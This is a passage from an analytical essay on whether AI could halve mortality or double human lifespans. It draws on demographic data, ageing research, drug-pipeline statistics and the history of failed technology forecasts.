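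Jones also gives a simpler example, in which a fixed number of people are born each year, everyone lives equally long, and the planner doesn't discount the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent, but extending it by 10 percent justifies at most 9 percent. So the large fall in the acceptable risk doesn't depend on how Jones discounts the future.

### How long past halvings took

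Death rates have halved before. *Age-Adjusted Death Rates for Selected Causes by Race and Sex*, an official set of historical tables, gives a rate of 2,518 per 100,000 in 1900 for the states that then registered deaths. By CDC's *Age-adjusted death rates for selected causes of death*, from the US public health agency, the rate was 1,339 in 1960 and 1,223 in 1970, so it reached half its 1900 level some time in the 1960s. Measured from 1950 instead, it fell from 1,446 to 724 in 2018. Both halvings took between 60 and 70 years, an average fall of about 1 percent a year. (They overlap, so they aren't two separate pieces of evidence.)

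In the second period, from 1950 to 2018, US life expectancy rose from about 68 years to about 79. That gain of about 11 years is somewhat larger than expected under the eight-year rule, partly because infant deaths fell by much more than half.

The causes of the decline changed over the century. Most of the early gains came from fewer deaths from infectious disease among infants and children, which PRB, a population research organisation, attributes to better public health, medicine and living standards. The recorded death rate from heart disease rose from 265 per 100,000 in 1900 to 589 in 1950, though some of the rise may reflect changes in how doctors and statisticians classified deaths. Deaths from everything except heart disease, stroke and cancer fell by about three quarters.

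After 1950, heart disease and stroke supplied most of the improvement:

| Cause | Deaths per 100,000, 1950 | Deaths per 100,000, 2018 | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 589 | 164 | 59% |
| Stroke | 181 | 37 | 20% |
| Cancer | 194 | 149 | 6% |
| Everything else | 483 | 374 | 15% |

Cancer death rates rose until about 1990, then fell. Europe also had a "cardiovascular revolution". Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, attribute its rapid spread to better living conditions, wider access to health care and healthier habits. Progress therefore depended on people getting treatment and changing how they lived, as well as on new drugs.

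Reducing deaths from heart disease and stroke can't halve mortality again. Together they made up 28 percent of the 2018 death rate, so eliminating both would achieve little more than half of the reduction needed. To halve again in 25 years, the death rate would have to fall by 2.7 percent a year, nearly three times the past average. That would be remarkable, but it is far less than Jones assumes.

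### What curing heart disease and cancer would add

Jones suggests that AI might cure cancer and heart disease. Ahmad et al. report that heart disease caused 22 percent of American deaths in 2025 and cancer 20 percent. If AI cured both completely, the death rate would at first fall by about 43 percent, close to the halving Jones assumes.

Official statisticians have estimated how much longer people would live if one cause of death were eliminated. They remove its deaths at every age, leave all other death rates unchanged and recalculate life expectancy. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* estimates that a newborn at that time had a 31 percent chance of eventually dying of heart disease and a 22 percent chance of dying of cancer. Eliminating heart disease would have added almost four years to life expectancy.

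The eight-year rule gives similar results. If a cause accounts for a share s of deaths at every age, eliminating it adds

8 × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − s)) years

For heart disease, with s at 0.31, this comes to 4.3 years, slightly above the official estimate. For cancer it comes to about 2.9 years, though the true gain is probably a little larger because cancer tends to kill people younger than heart disease does. Eliminating both in 2025, when they caused 43 percent of deaths, would add about 6.4 years.

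These gains are small because most people who die of heart disease or cancer are old, and other causes would soon kill many of them. A typical American aged 75 to 84 has a 4.1 percent chance of dying within a year. Curing both diseases might reduce that to 2.3 percent, but the risk of dying from strokes, infections, dementia and falls would keep rising with age. In six or seven years, those other causes would bring the risk back to 4.1 percent.

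The calculation assumes that curing one disease leaves the others unchanged, so it could overstate or understate the gain. People saved from a heart attack may be frailer than average and die sooner of something else. But a treatment that protected blood vessels could also prevent strokes, kidney failure and some dementia. Neither correction would bring the gain close to 80 years.

### Whether life expectancy gains are slowing

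US life expectancy reached a record 79.0 years in 2024, up from 78.4 the year before, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026). Demographers have disagreed since at least 2002 about how much further it can rise in rich countries. That year, James Oeppen and James Vaupel pointed out that women's life expectancy in the leading country had risen by about three months a year for 160 years. By the eight-year rule, continuing at that pace requires death rates to fall by about 2.1 percent a year at every age. Even then, gaining eight years of life would take 32 years, and gaining 80 would take 320.

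Jay Olshansky, a public health researcher at the University of Illinois Chicago, has argued for decades that the trend can't continue. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), he and his colleagues found that gains had slowed considerably in the eight countries with the highest life expectancy between 1990 and 2019. Average life expectancy rose over the period, but the maximum human lifespan did not, according to *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

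Olshansky's explanation, TIME reports, is that clean water, vaccines, surgery and other established measures have nearly reached the limit of what they can achieve. Saving a baby adds nearly 80 years to one life, while saving an 80-year-old adds fewer than ten. Early progress raised the average quickly because many children were dying. Very few are now, so preventing every American death before the age of 25 would add only about one year to life expectancy at 2025 death rates.

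Olshansky thinks people could live much longer only if medicine altered the biology of ageing itself, which it can't yet do. Anyone who expects AI to make that possible could therefore accept all of his data and still reject his forecast for the century. The slowdown also doesn't prove that life expectancy has a permanent ceiling, and earlier predictions of one have failed.

Life expectancy based on a single year's death rates can drop suddenly in a pandemic. Cohort life expectancy instead measures how long people born in a given year actually live, so researchers have to forecast it when many of those people are still alive. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) used six methods to forecast it for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries.

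Among people born between 1900 and 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. For people born after 1938, the forecast rise is 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, which is 37 to 52 percent slower. None of the generations studied is forecast to live to 100 on average.

Andrade and his co-authors also tested whether their methods are too pessimistic. They used five of them to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1919 and 1938, which is already known, and some methods underestimated it. The widely used Lee–Carter method was wrong by 2.4 years on average. Its forecasts for people born between 1939 and 1958 fall 3.0 years short of the old trend, so an error of the same size would explain most of that slowdown. The CP-splines method was wrong by only 0.4 years, and its forecasts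 for the later group still fall 2.8 years short, which is much better evidence that the slowdown is real.

The strongest evidence comes from deaths that have already happened. In Switzerland, smaller gains before age 5 account for 54 percent of the slowdown, and those before age 20 for 70 percent. Everyone in the study has already passed those ages, so future medicine can't change that part of the slowdown.

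The researchers then doubled the forecast pace of future progress at every age. The Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the 0.52 years of the earlier generations. This makes a return to the old trend unlikely for people now alive, even if medicine improves much faster. But doubling the pace is a smaller change than Jones assumes. If death rates would otherwise fall by 1.5 percent a year, doubling that to 3 percent would take about 45 years to bring them to half of what they would have been. If AI instead halved all death rates within ten years, most people now alive would gain much more than in the study's optimistic case.

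Bonnet and his co-authors reach a more hopeful conclusion by looking within countries. They compared 450 regions of Western Europe, home to about 400 million people, from 1992 to 2019. On average, men gained about 100 days of life expectancy a year in the 1990s but only 55 days by 2018–19. The gain for women fell from 72 days to 35. Most of the slowdown was in regions where people already died younger:

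| Average yearly gain in life expectancy | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| Men, leading tenth of regions | 90 days | 77 days |
| Men, lowest tenth of regions | 129 days | 59 days |
| Women, leading tenth of regions | 60 days | 44 days |
| Women, lowest tenth of regions | 94 days | 39 days |

Bonnet and his co-authors infer that life expectancy has not yet reached its limit, because people in places such as northern Italy and Switzerland keep living longer. They describe progress in the leading regions as remarkably stable, though the gain for women there fell by about a quarter. The regions that led in the 1990s slowed down, and others overtook them. Some of this change may come from people moving between regions. Men in the western part of central London rose from 132nd place in life expectancy in 2005 to first in 2019, and an influx of rich, healthy residents could produce such a rise without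 anyone living longer.

Still, the age pattern supports the view that the slowdown isn't mainly biological. Among women aged 55 to 74, the risk of dying fell by 2.1 percent a year in the 1990s but by only 0.7 percent a year in the 2010s. Among people aged 75 to 84, who are closer to any natural limit, it kept falling by about 1.5 percent a year. Bonnet and his co-authors point to smoking, alcohol, poor diet and weak local economies. In western Germany, for instance, women took up smoking later than in other countries, and more of them are now dying of it. Health services could prevent many of these deaths without new science.

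All three groups of researchers find that average gains in life expectancy have slowed, and they disagree mainly about how much room for improvement remains. That disagreement affects whether we should expect rich countries to gain another eight years within a few decades or much later. At the 2010s pace of the leading regions, an eight-year gain would take about 38 years for men and 66 for women. Even the optimists' evidence gives no reason to expect life expectancy to double.

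### What slowing ageing would change

Most medicine treats one disease at a time and doesn't change how steeply death rates rise with age. Slowing ageing would make death rates take longer to double as people get older.

If people aged at half the normal speed after 30, a 70-year-old would have the death rate that a 50-year-old has now. Assuming that life expectancy starts at 80 and ageing normally doubles death rates every eight years, life expectancy would rise to about 115. To reach 160, people would have to age about three and a half times more slowly after 30. That is a huge change, but it is easier to imagine than making every disease and accident a thousand times less deadly.

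If ageing stopped altogether, an American who kept the death rate of the 45–54 age group for life would live another 260 years on average. Jones's model describes this sort of world.

People who were already old would gain less from slower ageing. On the same assumptions, a 70-year-old now has about 16 years left. Ageing at half speed from then on would add about six years, roughly the same as halving all death rates. People who were still young when the treatment arrived would gain the most, mostly decades later.

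Slower ageing would also make age-related disease much less common at any given age, as *Tragedy and delight*, an essay on the ethics of slowing ageing, points out. A cure for cancer alone would leave many of the people it saved with failing hearts, joints or memories. Slower ageing would keep people healthy for longer as well as extending their lives.

Ageing at half the normal speed would lengthen life by about 44 percent. In Jones's formula, with 10 percent growth and risk aversion of 2, that raises the acceptable risk to about 20 percent. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on whether AI could slow ageing than on whether it could cure the main diseases of old age.

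The best evidence that ageing can change comes from animals. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay on the biology of ageing, describes how silencing one gene in a worm nearly doubled its lifespan. Researchers have also tried removing senescent cells, which no longer work properly and release substances that inflame the tissue around them. A third approach, epigenetic reprogramming, resets chemical marks that control which genes are active, and has lengthened the remaining lives of old animals. These experiments show that the speed of ageing isn't fixed in every species. They are much weaker evidence about people, because a worm lives for only a few weeks and its biology is far simpler.

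Some researchers have expected only a modest effect in people. The longevity campaigner Aubrey de Grey, in *Escape Velocity* (2004), cites the biologist David Sinclair and others as expecting human lifespan to increase by perhaps 30 percent. In Jones's formula, a gain that size would justify a risk of about 16 percent. De Grey thinks these researchers are too cautious, because a first success could lead to much larger ones. Early treatments might keep people alive until better ones arrived, and those might keep them alive until the next.

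Under the Gompertz pattern, each year of ageing raises an adult's risk of dying by about 9 percent. To keep that risk from rising as people grow older, medicine would have to cut the death rate at every age by about 8 percent a year. That would halve it every eight years, compared with 68 years for the most recent halving in the United States.

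## Whether AI could speed up medicine enough

Some leaders of AI companies expect AI to speed up medical progress enormously. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, makes the fullest case for it. He runs Anthropic and wrote the essay in 2024. His argument about lifespan has three steps:

1. Once AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can direct experiments, biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.
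2. A century of ordinary progress would roughly double the human lifespan, to about 150 years, because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century.
3. Lifespan could therefore double within 5 to 10 years of such AI.

Amodei calls his predictions guesses. He concedes in a footnote that even if medicine had doubled the lifespan in that time, people might not know it yet. At Davos in January 2025, he called a doubling "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

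Demis Hassabis has made an even broader forecast. He heads Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. When an interviewer asked him in April 2025 whether AI could end all disease, he answered "Maybe within the next decade or so" (Business Today, 2025). He has also said that AI might cut the time needed to develop a drug from ten years to months or even weeks, according to Techzim's *The Boldest Claim Yet* (2025). By 2026 he was less specific about dates, and was quoted as hoping to solve all disease "one day" (Song, *Google DeepMind CEO claims goal of "solving all disease" through AI drug discovery*, 2026). In August he announced that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug design, to help cure diseases such as cancer, according to the blog post *Cure all disease* (2026).

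If Hassabis is right, mortality will fall by much more than half. He explained in the 2025 interview that researchers who know a protein's structure and function can design molecules that bind to it. But designing such a molecule is an early step in making a drug, and the later steps take most of the time.

### Where a century of progress would lead

Amodei defends his first step by arguing that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, produce more than half of all progress in biology. His examples include genome sequencing and CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. He thinks more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as fast. The same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck, and many of the discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing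 tool. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and cells grow only so fast.

The CRISPR example is good evidence that biologists sometimes overlook discoveries they could have made sooner. But such discoveries are much easier to identify than the ideas that looked equally promising and failed. Testing ideas also takes longer than having them. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. These scientists mostly still run their own experiments, whereas Amodei describes AI that would run them too. For now, though, AI seems to produce ideas faster than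 laboratories can test them.

Amodei's second step is much weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century mostly because fewer children died, as he acknowledges. If a third of babies die at birth and everyone else lives to 60, life expectancy is 40. Saving every baby raises it to 60, although no adult lives any longer. Rich countries have already made nearly all of the gain that comes from preventing child deaths.

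Amodei replies that smooth trends usually have many causes, so science would probably find some way to continue this one. Women's life expectancy in the leading country supports him, since it kept rising by about three months a year even after childhood deaths had become rare. But that pace adds only 25 years in a century, and reaching 150 would take about 75. Amodei cites a larger gain of 35 years, but repeating it would bring life expectancy only to about 110. He gets 150 only by assuming that progress multiplies lifespans instead of adding years to them.

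Halving the death rate, as in Jones's paper, is much easier than adding 100 years of life. Past halvings of the US death rate took 60 to 70 years, so the rate would halve again if AI compressed that much ordinary progress into a decade. Amodei's first step could therefore halve mortality but add only about 8 of the 100 years.

Doubling lifespans would require drugs that slow ageing. Amodei mentions drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. Coey (2026), in an essay on AI and health spending, cites a US government programme that tests such drugs in mice. Its best result came from rapamycin, which lengthened the animals' lives by about 10 percent. The same percentage increase would add about eight years to a human life.

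### From a target to an approved drug

A new drug usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body that researchers think drives a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. Doctors then test it in people in three phases, and a regulator decides whether the company may sell it. The whole process takes 12 to 15 years and costs about $2.6 billion per approved drug, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), which collects figures from earlier studies.

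The table uses pass rates and phase lengths published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The usual time for the first stage comes from the review article *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

| Stage | Usual time | Share that moves on | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to drug candidate | 3–5 years | | 18 months in one well-documented case |
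| Cell and animal tests | 1–2 years | | Some time saved |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20–100 people | Several months | about 70% | More candidates pass |
| Phase 2: first real test of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Up to 2 years | about 33% | Little clear change |
| Phase 3: large comparison, 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Too early to know |
| FDA review | about 10 months | | Little so far |

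At these rates, only about 6 percent of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through all three phases. OpenAI cites a similar figure, 7.9 percent, for the share that reach approval, and a median of 8.3 years in clinical development. The 8.3 years is longer than the phases themselves take, partly because companies need time to plan each trial and recruit patients.

AI has clearly shortened the first stage. Insilico Medicine used it to choose a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a drug, now called rentosertib. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's paper on the discovery, reports that this took about 18 months. That saved one and a half to three and a half years.

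This stage is still getting easier. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) that its general-purpose models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11 percent of the designs bound their targets, according to UA.News's summary of a *Nature* report. If every design has that chance, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that binds.

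But molecules that bind are already plentiful. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, notes that databases list more than a million compounds that act on some biological target, while companies sell only a few thousand drugs. A drug must also reach the right tissue, stay there long enough, do no serious harm and make patients better. Shaywitz cites a similar argument by Daphne Koller, founder of the drug company insitro, that AI has become good at designing molecules to fit a target, but often the wrong target, because researchers don't know which molecules in the body cause most diseases.

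Shaywitz and his co-authors modelled the whole process and found that better odds in clinical trials, especially Phase 2, would help the most. Safer molecules alone can't do much, because 70 percent of drugs already pass Phase 1. Approvals would rise by at most 43 percent if every drug passed Phase 1, but would triple if every drug passed Phase 2.

Earlier tools improved without making drug research more productive. OpenAI reports that DNA sequencing has improved a billion-fold, yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, after adjusting for inflation. Some of that decline may come from higher safety standards and competition with good existing drugs, but it is still a reason to judge AI by its effect on patients.

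### What the trials have found

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, a 2024 analysis, found that 80 to 90 percent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase 1 and about 40 percent passed Phase 2. Boston Consulting Group did the analysis, on about two dozen molecules, according to ProMarket, a publication on economics and business. How good these results are depends on what we compare them with. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a lower benchmark from the data company PitchBook:

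| | AI-discovered | Benchmark in ProMarket | Benchmark from PitchBook | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass Phase 1 | 80–90% | about 50% | 40–65% | about 70% |
| Pass Phase 2 | about 40% | about 40% | 29% | about 33% |
| Pass both | about 34% | 20% | about 15% | 23% |

AI-discovered drugs are thus 1.5 to 2.2 times as likely to pass both Phase 1 and Phase 2. Most of the advantage comes from Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. The Phase 2 success rate appears to be based on only about 10 trials, and four successes in 10 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

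Rentosertib has the best-known Phase 2 result. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the trial, in which doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients kept taking their usual medicines. Researchers measured how much air each patient could breathe out after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease gets worse. This volume rose by 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 in the placebo group. *TechBio 3.0* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 millilitres.

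This result is promising, but each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether people live longer. The first patient in a Phase 3 trial received the drug in September 2026. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo for a year in about 320 patients, and AIAIAI.FYI reports that the main results should come in late 2029.

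Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. In two Phase 3 trials, about 70 percent of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo. One of the trials had 1,108 participants, according to RTTNews. The pill also did better than an approved rival in a direct comparison (Gardner, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, 2026). The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*, 2026). As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed (IntuitionLabs, *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals*, 2026).

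Even if zasocitinib succeeds, it will be weak evidence that AI can reduce mortality, because few people die of psoriasis. The firm that discovered the drug combined machine learning with physics simulations, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". The firm identified the compound in 2020, so even a drug that passed every trial will have taken about seven years to go from a promising molecule to a regulatory decision.

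A cancer treatment from Merck and Moderna may matter more for death rates. It uses AI to choose which features of each patient's tumour to attack, and doctors give it with an existing drug, Keytruda. In 2026 the companies announced that it had lengthened the time before the cancer returned or spread in a Phase 3 trial. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) describes this as a way to make decisions for individual patients rather than to develop drugs in general, but that distinction hardly matters for mortality if the patients live longer.

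Other AI-assisted drugs have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, but the drug got no further than an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). IntuitionLabs reports that Schrödinger stopped work on another drug in 2025 after it caused two deaths. Shaywitz and his co-authors call the clinical effects of AI so far "disappointingly limited". But all these trials test drugs that researchers designed with the AI of several years ago. Today's models are much better, and drugs designed with them are too new to have a record in patients, so the trials don't rule out that the newer drugs will do better.

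### Ways to shorten the trials

Amodei's main reply is that trials are slow because most new drugs barely work. If a disease kills 10 percent of patients within a year, a trial needs about 13,500 patients in each group to show, by the usual statistical standards, that a drug cuts the death rate to 9 percent. If the drug cuts it to 5 percent, about 430 per group are enough. Amodei points out that regulators approved the Covid-19 vaccines after nine months, and he thinks two months would have been possible.

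That example suits his argument unusually well because, during a pandemic, many people in a trial catch the disease within weeks, so researchers soon learn whether a vaccine works. But even an excellent drug against ageing would need a very long trial if researchers had to count deaths. If a drug halved the speed of ageing, the death rate among people taking it would be only 4 percent lower after one year and 35 percent lower after ten.

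Researchers might instead use a surrogate measure, an early sign that stands in for a later outcome, as blood pressure does for strokes. Amodei thinks a reliable measure of how fast people age may be the most important missing tool. But researchers first have to show that a drug which improves the surrogate also improves the outcome. Shaywitz worked on such measures at Merck and found that even persuading a company to rely on one took a great deal of evidence, and regulators demand more. Blood samples from old studies could speed up the search, because researchers already know how long the donors lived, but the samples can't show that changing the measure would have changed the lifespan. A validated measure also helps a company's competitors, so Shaywitz suggests that governments and foundations may need to pay for the work.

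Simulations could save time by rejecting bad drugs before anyone takes them. AI companies already run virtual trials, and KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* gives an example of a failure these might prevent. In 2026 a Novartis drug for a rare muscle disease failed a late trial after the company had predicted sales of up to $5 billion a year. But simulations work best where researchers already understand the biology, and Koller objects that researchers don't understand the biology of most diseases.

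AI can also find suitable patients faster and handle paperwork. OpenAI cites an estimate that such tools could shorten clinical trials by more than 20 percent, or about 1.7 of the 8.3 years. Investors disagree about how much more AI could help. In replies to Primack and Rychlewski, Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners expects better biological data and faster regulation to transform the industry eventually. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital fears that AI will help with writing and statistics but not with the hard work of running a trial at hundreds of hospitals.

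Based on what already looks achievable, AI might save about two and a half years in drug discovery and 1.7 years in trials. If the FDA also approved every good drug instantly, that would save another ten months. Together these changes would cut the typical 13 or 14 years it takes to develop a drug to between eight and nine, which would be very valuable but far short of a tenfold speedup.

Progress could still become ten times faster even if no single drug reached patients ten times faster. If companies tested ten times as many good drugs at once, patients would get ten times as many new treatments each year after an initial wait of eight or nine years. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year. At $2.6 billion each, 500 would cost $1.3 trillion a year, or about 4 percent of US GDP. A rich country could afford that if the drugs were good enough, but it would also need many more patients willing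 to join trials.

### From approval to fewer deaths

Amodei argues that medicine has an unusually good record of getting its inventions to people once they work. Some inventions do spread quickly. Effective combinations of HIV drugs reached American patients around 1996, and the US death rate from HIV fell by 47 percent the next year. These patients were very ill, doctors knew who they were, and the drugs worked quickly.

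Hepatitis C treatment has spread more slowly. At the end of 2013 the FDA approved the first of a new group of pills that cure more than nine in ten patients. By a US government estimate, only about a third of the Americans diagnosed between 2013 and 2021 had been cured. Many had trouble paying for the drugs or getting insurers to cover them, and others never came back for treatment.

Prevention takes even longer to reduce deaths. The FDA approved the first vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, in 2006. Girls usually get the vaccine at 11 or 12, but the cancer kills mostly women in middle age or later, so much of the drop in deaths will come after 2040. A drug that slowed ageing would reduce deaths after a similar delay.

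Suppose AI finds an excellent treatment for heart disease in 2028. If testing and approval take six years, and half the patients who need the treatment are taking it five years after that, it won't have its full effect on death rates until some time after 2039. Mortality could halve within ten years of powerful AI arriving only if several treatments for major diseases reached patients about as fast as the HIV drugs did.

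### Whether fast growth would lower mortality

Jones supposed that an AI able to raise growth to 10 percent would also produce life-saving inventions. Growth itself might also lower mortality, because richer people can buy better health.

The demographer Samuel Preston showed in 1975 that life expectancy rises steeply with income in poor countries and much less in rich ones. He also found that people at any given income lived longer in the 1960s than in the 1930s, and estimated that rising income explained only 10 to 25 percent of the worldwide gain between those decades. The rest came from changes such as vaccines, antibiotics and malaria control. Among rich countries today, the link between income and life expectancy is weak. For example, output per person in the United States is at least 50 percent higher than in Japan or Spain, even after adjusting for prices, but Americans die about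 five years sooner.

The economies of China and Japan have both grown at close to 10 percent a year for long periods. In China, life expectancy rose from 67.8 years in 1981 to 74.8 in 2010, by official figures, while income per person grew about twelvefold. That is a gain of roughly three months a year, no faster than the long-run trend in the leading countries. China had made much larger gains before 1978, when its economy was growing more slowly but basic health care was spreading through the countryside. Japan's life expectancy rose faster, by about eight years between 1955 and 1973, which is about as much as halving every death rate would add today. But Japan was still reducing deaths among babies and could use medicines that other countries had already developed, while rich countries today would need new ones.

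An economy can also grow with almost no improvement in health. US income per person rose by about 15 percent between 2010 and 2019, while life expectancy stayed just under 79 years. Drug overdoses were one reason, and faster growth alone would not have prevented them.

Jones himself has given a better reason to expect a link. In a 2007 paper, he and the economist Robert Hall argued that richer societies should spend a growing share of their income on health, because a third car adds little to a good life but another year to enjoy everything else remains valuable. They suggested that the best share for the United States could exceed 30 percent of GDP by the middle of the century. Coey reports that the actual share has risen only from about 16 percent in 2007 to 18 percent now. He thinks AI could still prove them right if it makes much longer lives possible but expensive. People would have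 little reason to spend more if the treatments were cheap or didn't work.

If incomes grew 10 percent a year for 25 years and the share spent on health rose to 30 percent, health spending per person would be 18 times as high as now. By official estimates, US health spending per person rose about ninefold between 1960 and 2018, after adjusting for general inflation, while the age-adjusted death rate fell by 46 percent. If the spending caused all of that fall and the relationship holds, an 18-fold rise would cut death rates by about 55 percent, or by about a third if spending caused half of the fall.

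Even a third is probably too much to expect from money alone. Death rates fell partly because people smoked less, and much of the extra spending bought treatments that didn't exist in 1960. Part of an 18-fold rise would also go to higher pay for doctors and nurses rather than more care.

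## How earlier forecasts of transformative technology turned out

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also forecast a lifespan "far longer than ours" once people understood what makes them age. So one speech about a new technology contained both of Jones's hopes, much greater wealth and much lower mortality. More than 70 years later, American households still pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour, and US life expectancy has risen from about 70 years to 79.

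Strauss said he was giving a personal prediction, according to *Too Cheap to Meter*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history of the phrase. Electricity companies doubted him from the start. The president of one company called the idea a myth because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. Even with free fuel, customers would have had to pay for power stations and wires. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model rests on the same point.

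### Thinking machines and the Long Boom

Some early predictions about AI also came true decades late. In a 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, claimed that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2020). They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 30 years late. The theorem came about 30 to 60 years late, depending on what counts as important.

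Simon's best-known forecast was that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers usually date it to his 1965 book, but *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) traces it to 1960. The forecast was wrong by either date, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep many jobs, because firms would use machines only where their advantage over people was greatest. He thought people would do best at work in rough, changeable surroundings and at services that depend on meeting face to face. Jones and Tonetti give much the same list of tasks that people will keep for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building.

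The mathematician I. J. Good made a forecast closer to today's growth scenarios. In 1959 he predicted that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosion", after which people would no longer need to work. He guessed that the first useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he gave the date as 1978, and by 1970 he had moved it to around 1994, give or take ten years.

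The nearest precedent for a forecast of fast growth is "The Long Boom", a 1997 cover story in the magazine *Wired* by the futurists Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden. They promised "25 years of prosperity, freedom and a better environment for the whole world", as Dunn (2022) recalls in *The end of the Long Boom*. They predicted that computers, biotechnology and open markets would raise world growth to 6 percent a year by 2005. In a 1999 book, they and a third author called growth of 4 to 6 percent sustainable, according to a review from Knowledge at Wharton.

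World growth in fact averaged 3.4 percent a year in the 2000s and 3 percent in the 2010s, according to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects, June 2022* (2022). At those rates, the world economy grows 1.9-fold in 20 years, compared with 3.2-fold at 6 percent. The World Bank expects an even lower average of 2.5 percent for the 2020s, according to its *Global Economic Prospects* (2025).

Leyden has since argued that the story broadly came true. He points to China's rise and the internet's growth from 25 million users to 4 billion, in a passage quoted in Karpf's *The Curse of the Long Boom*. The essay had listed ten events that might spoil the boom, including a plague, and Leyden says all ten happened in some form without stopping it. Karpf objects that someone who reinterprets a forecast to make it right will learn nothing from it. Schwartz and Leyden had called their essay a scenario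 rather than a prediction, which makes most of it hard to score. But the growth figure can be checked, and it was nearly twice the actual rate.

The World Bank now hopes for a better decade in the 2030s, partly because of AI. In its well-managed scenario, world growth exceeds the 2000s average of 3.4 percent, Fortune (2026) reports. That average is well below the growth Schwartz and Leyden expected from the internet.

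### Promises of longer lives

When scientists announced a first draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said it would revolutionise "the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". The next year Francis Collins, who led the US project, and the geneticist Victor McKusick expected genetic tests to predict people's risk of about a dozen common conditions by 2010, and gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness to be available by 2020.

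Genetics did lead to some excellent treatments, including drugs for particular cancers and for cystic fibrosis. But most people with diabetes or high blood pressure still take drugs developed with little help from genomic research. In a 2010 study that followed about 19,000 women for 12 years, adding 101 genetic variants to the usual risk factors did not improve predictions of heart disease. The age-adjusted US death rate fell by about 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2018, no faster than before, though it might have fallen more slowly without genomic research.

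Aubrey de Grey made a more radical forecast in 2004. He gave a high probability that within ten years, if research received perhaps $100 million a year, scientists could take mice that had lived two thirds of their normal lifespan and triple the time they had left. A mouse that would normally die at three would start treatment at two and live to five. Researchers hadn't done this by 2014, but they never had that much money for it, so the failure is only weak evidence against his forecast. He was more cautious about people, and thought effective therapies for them were at least 25 years away and possibly 100.

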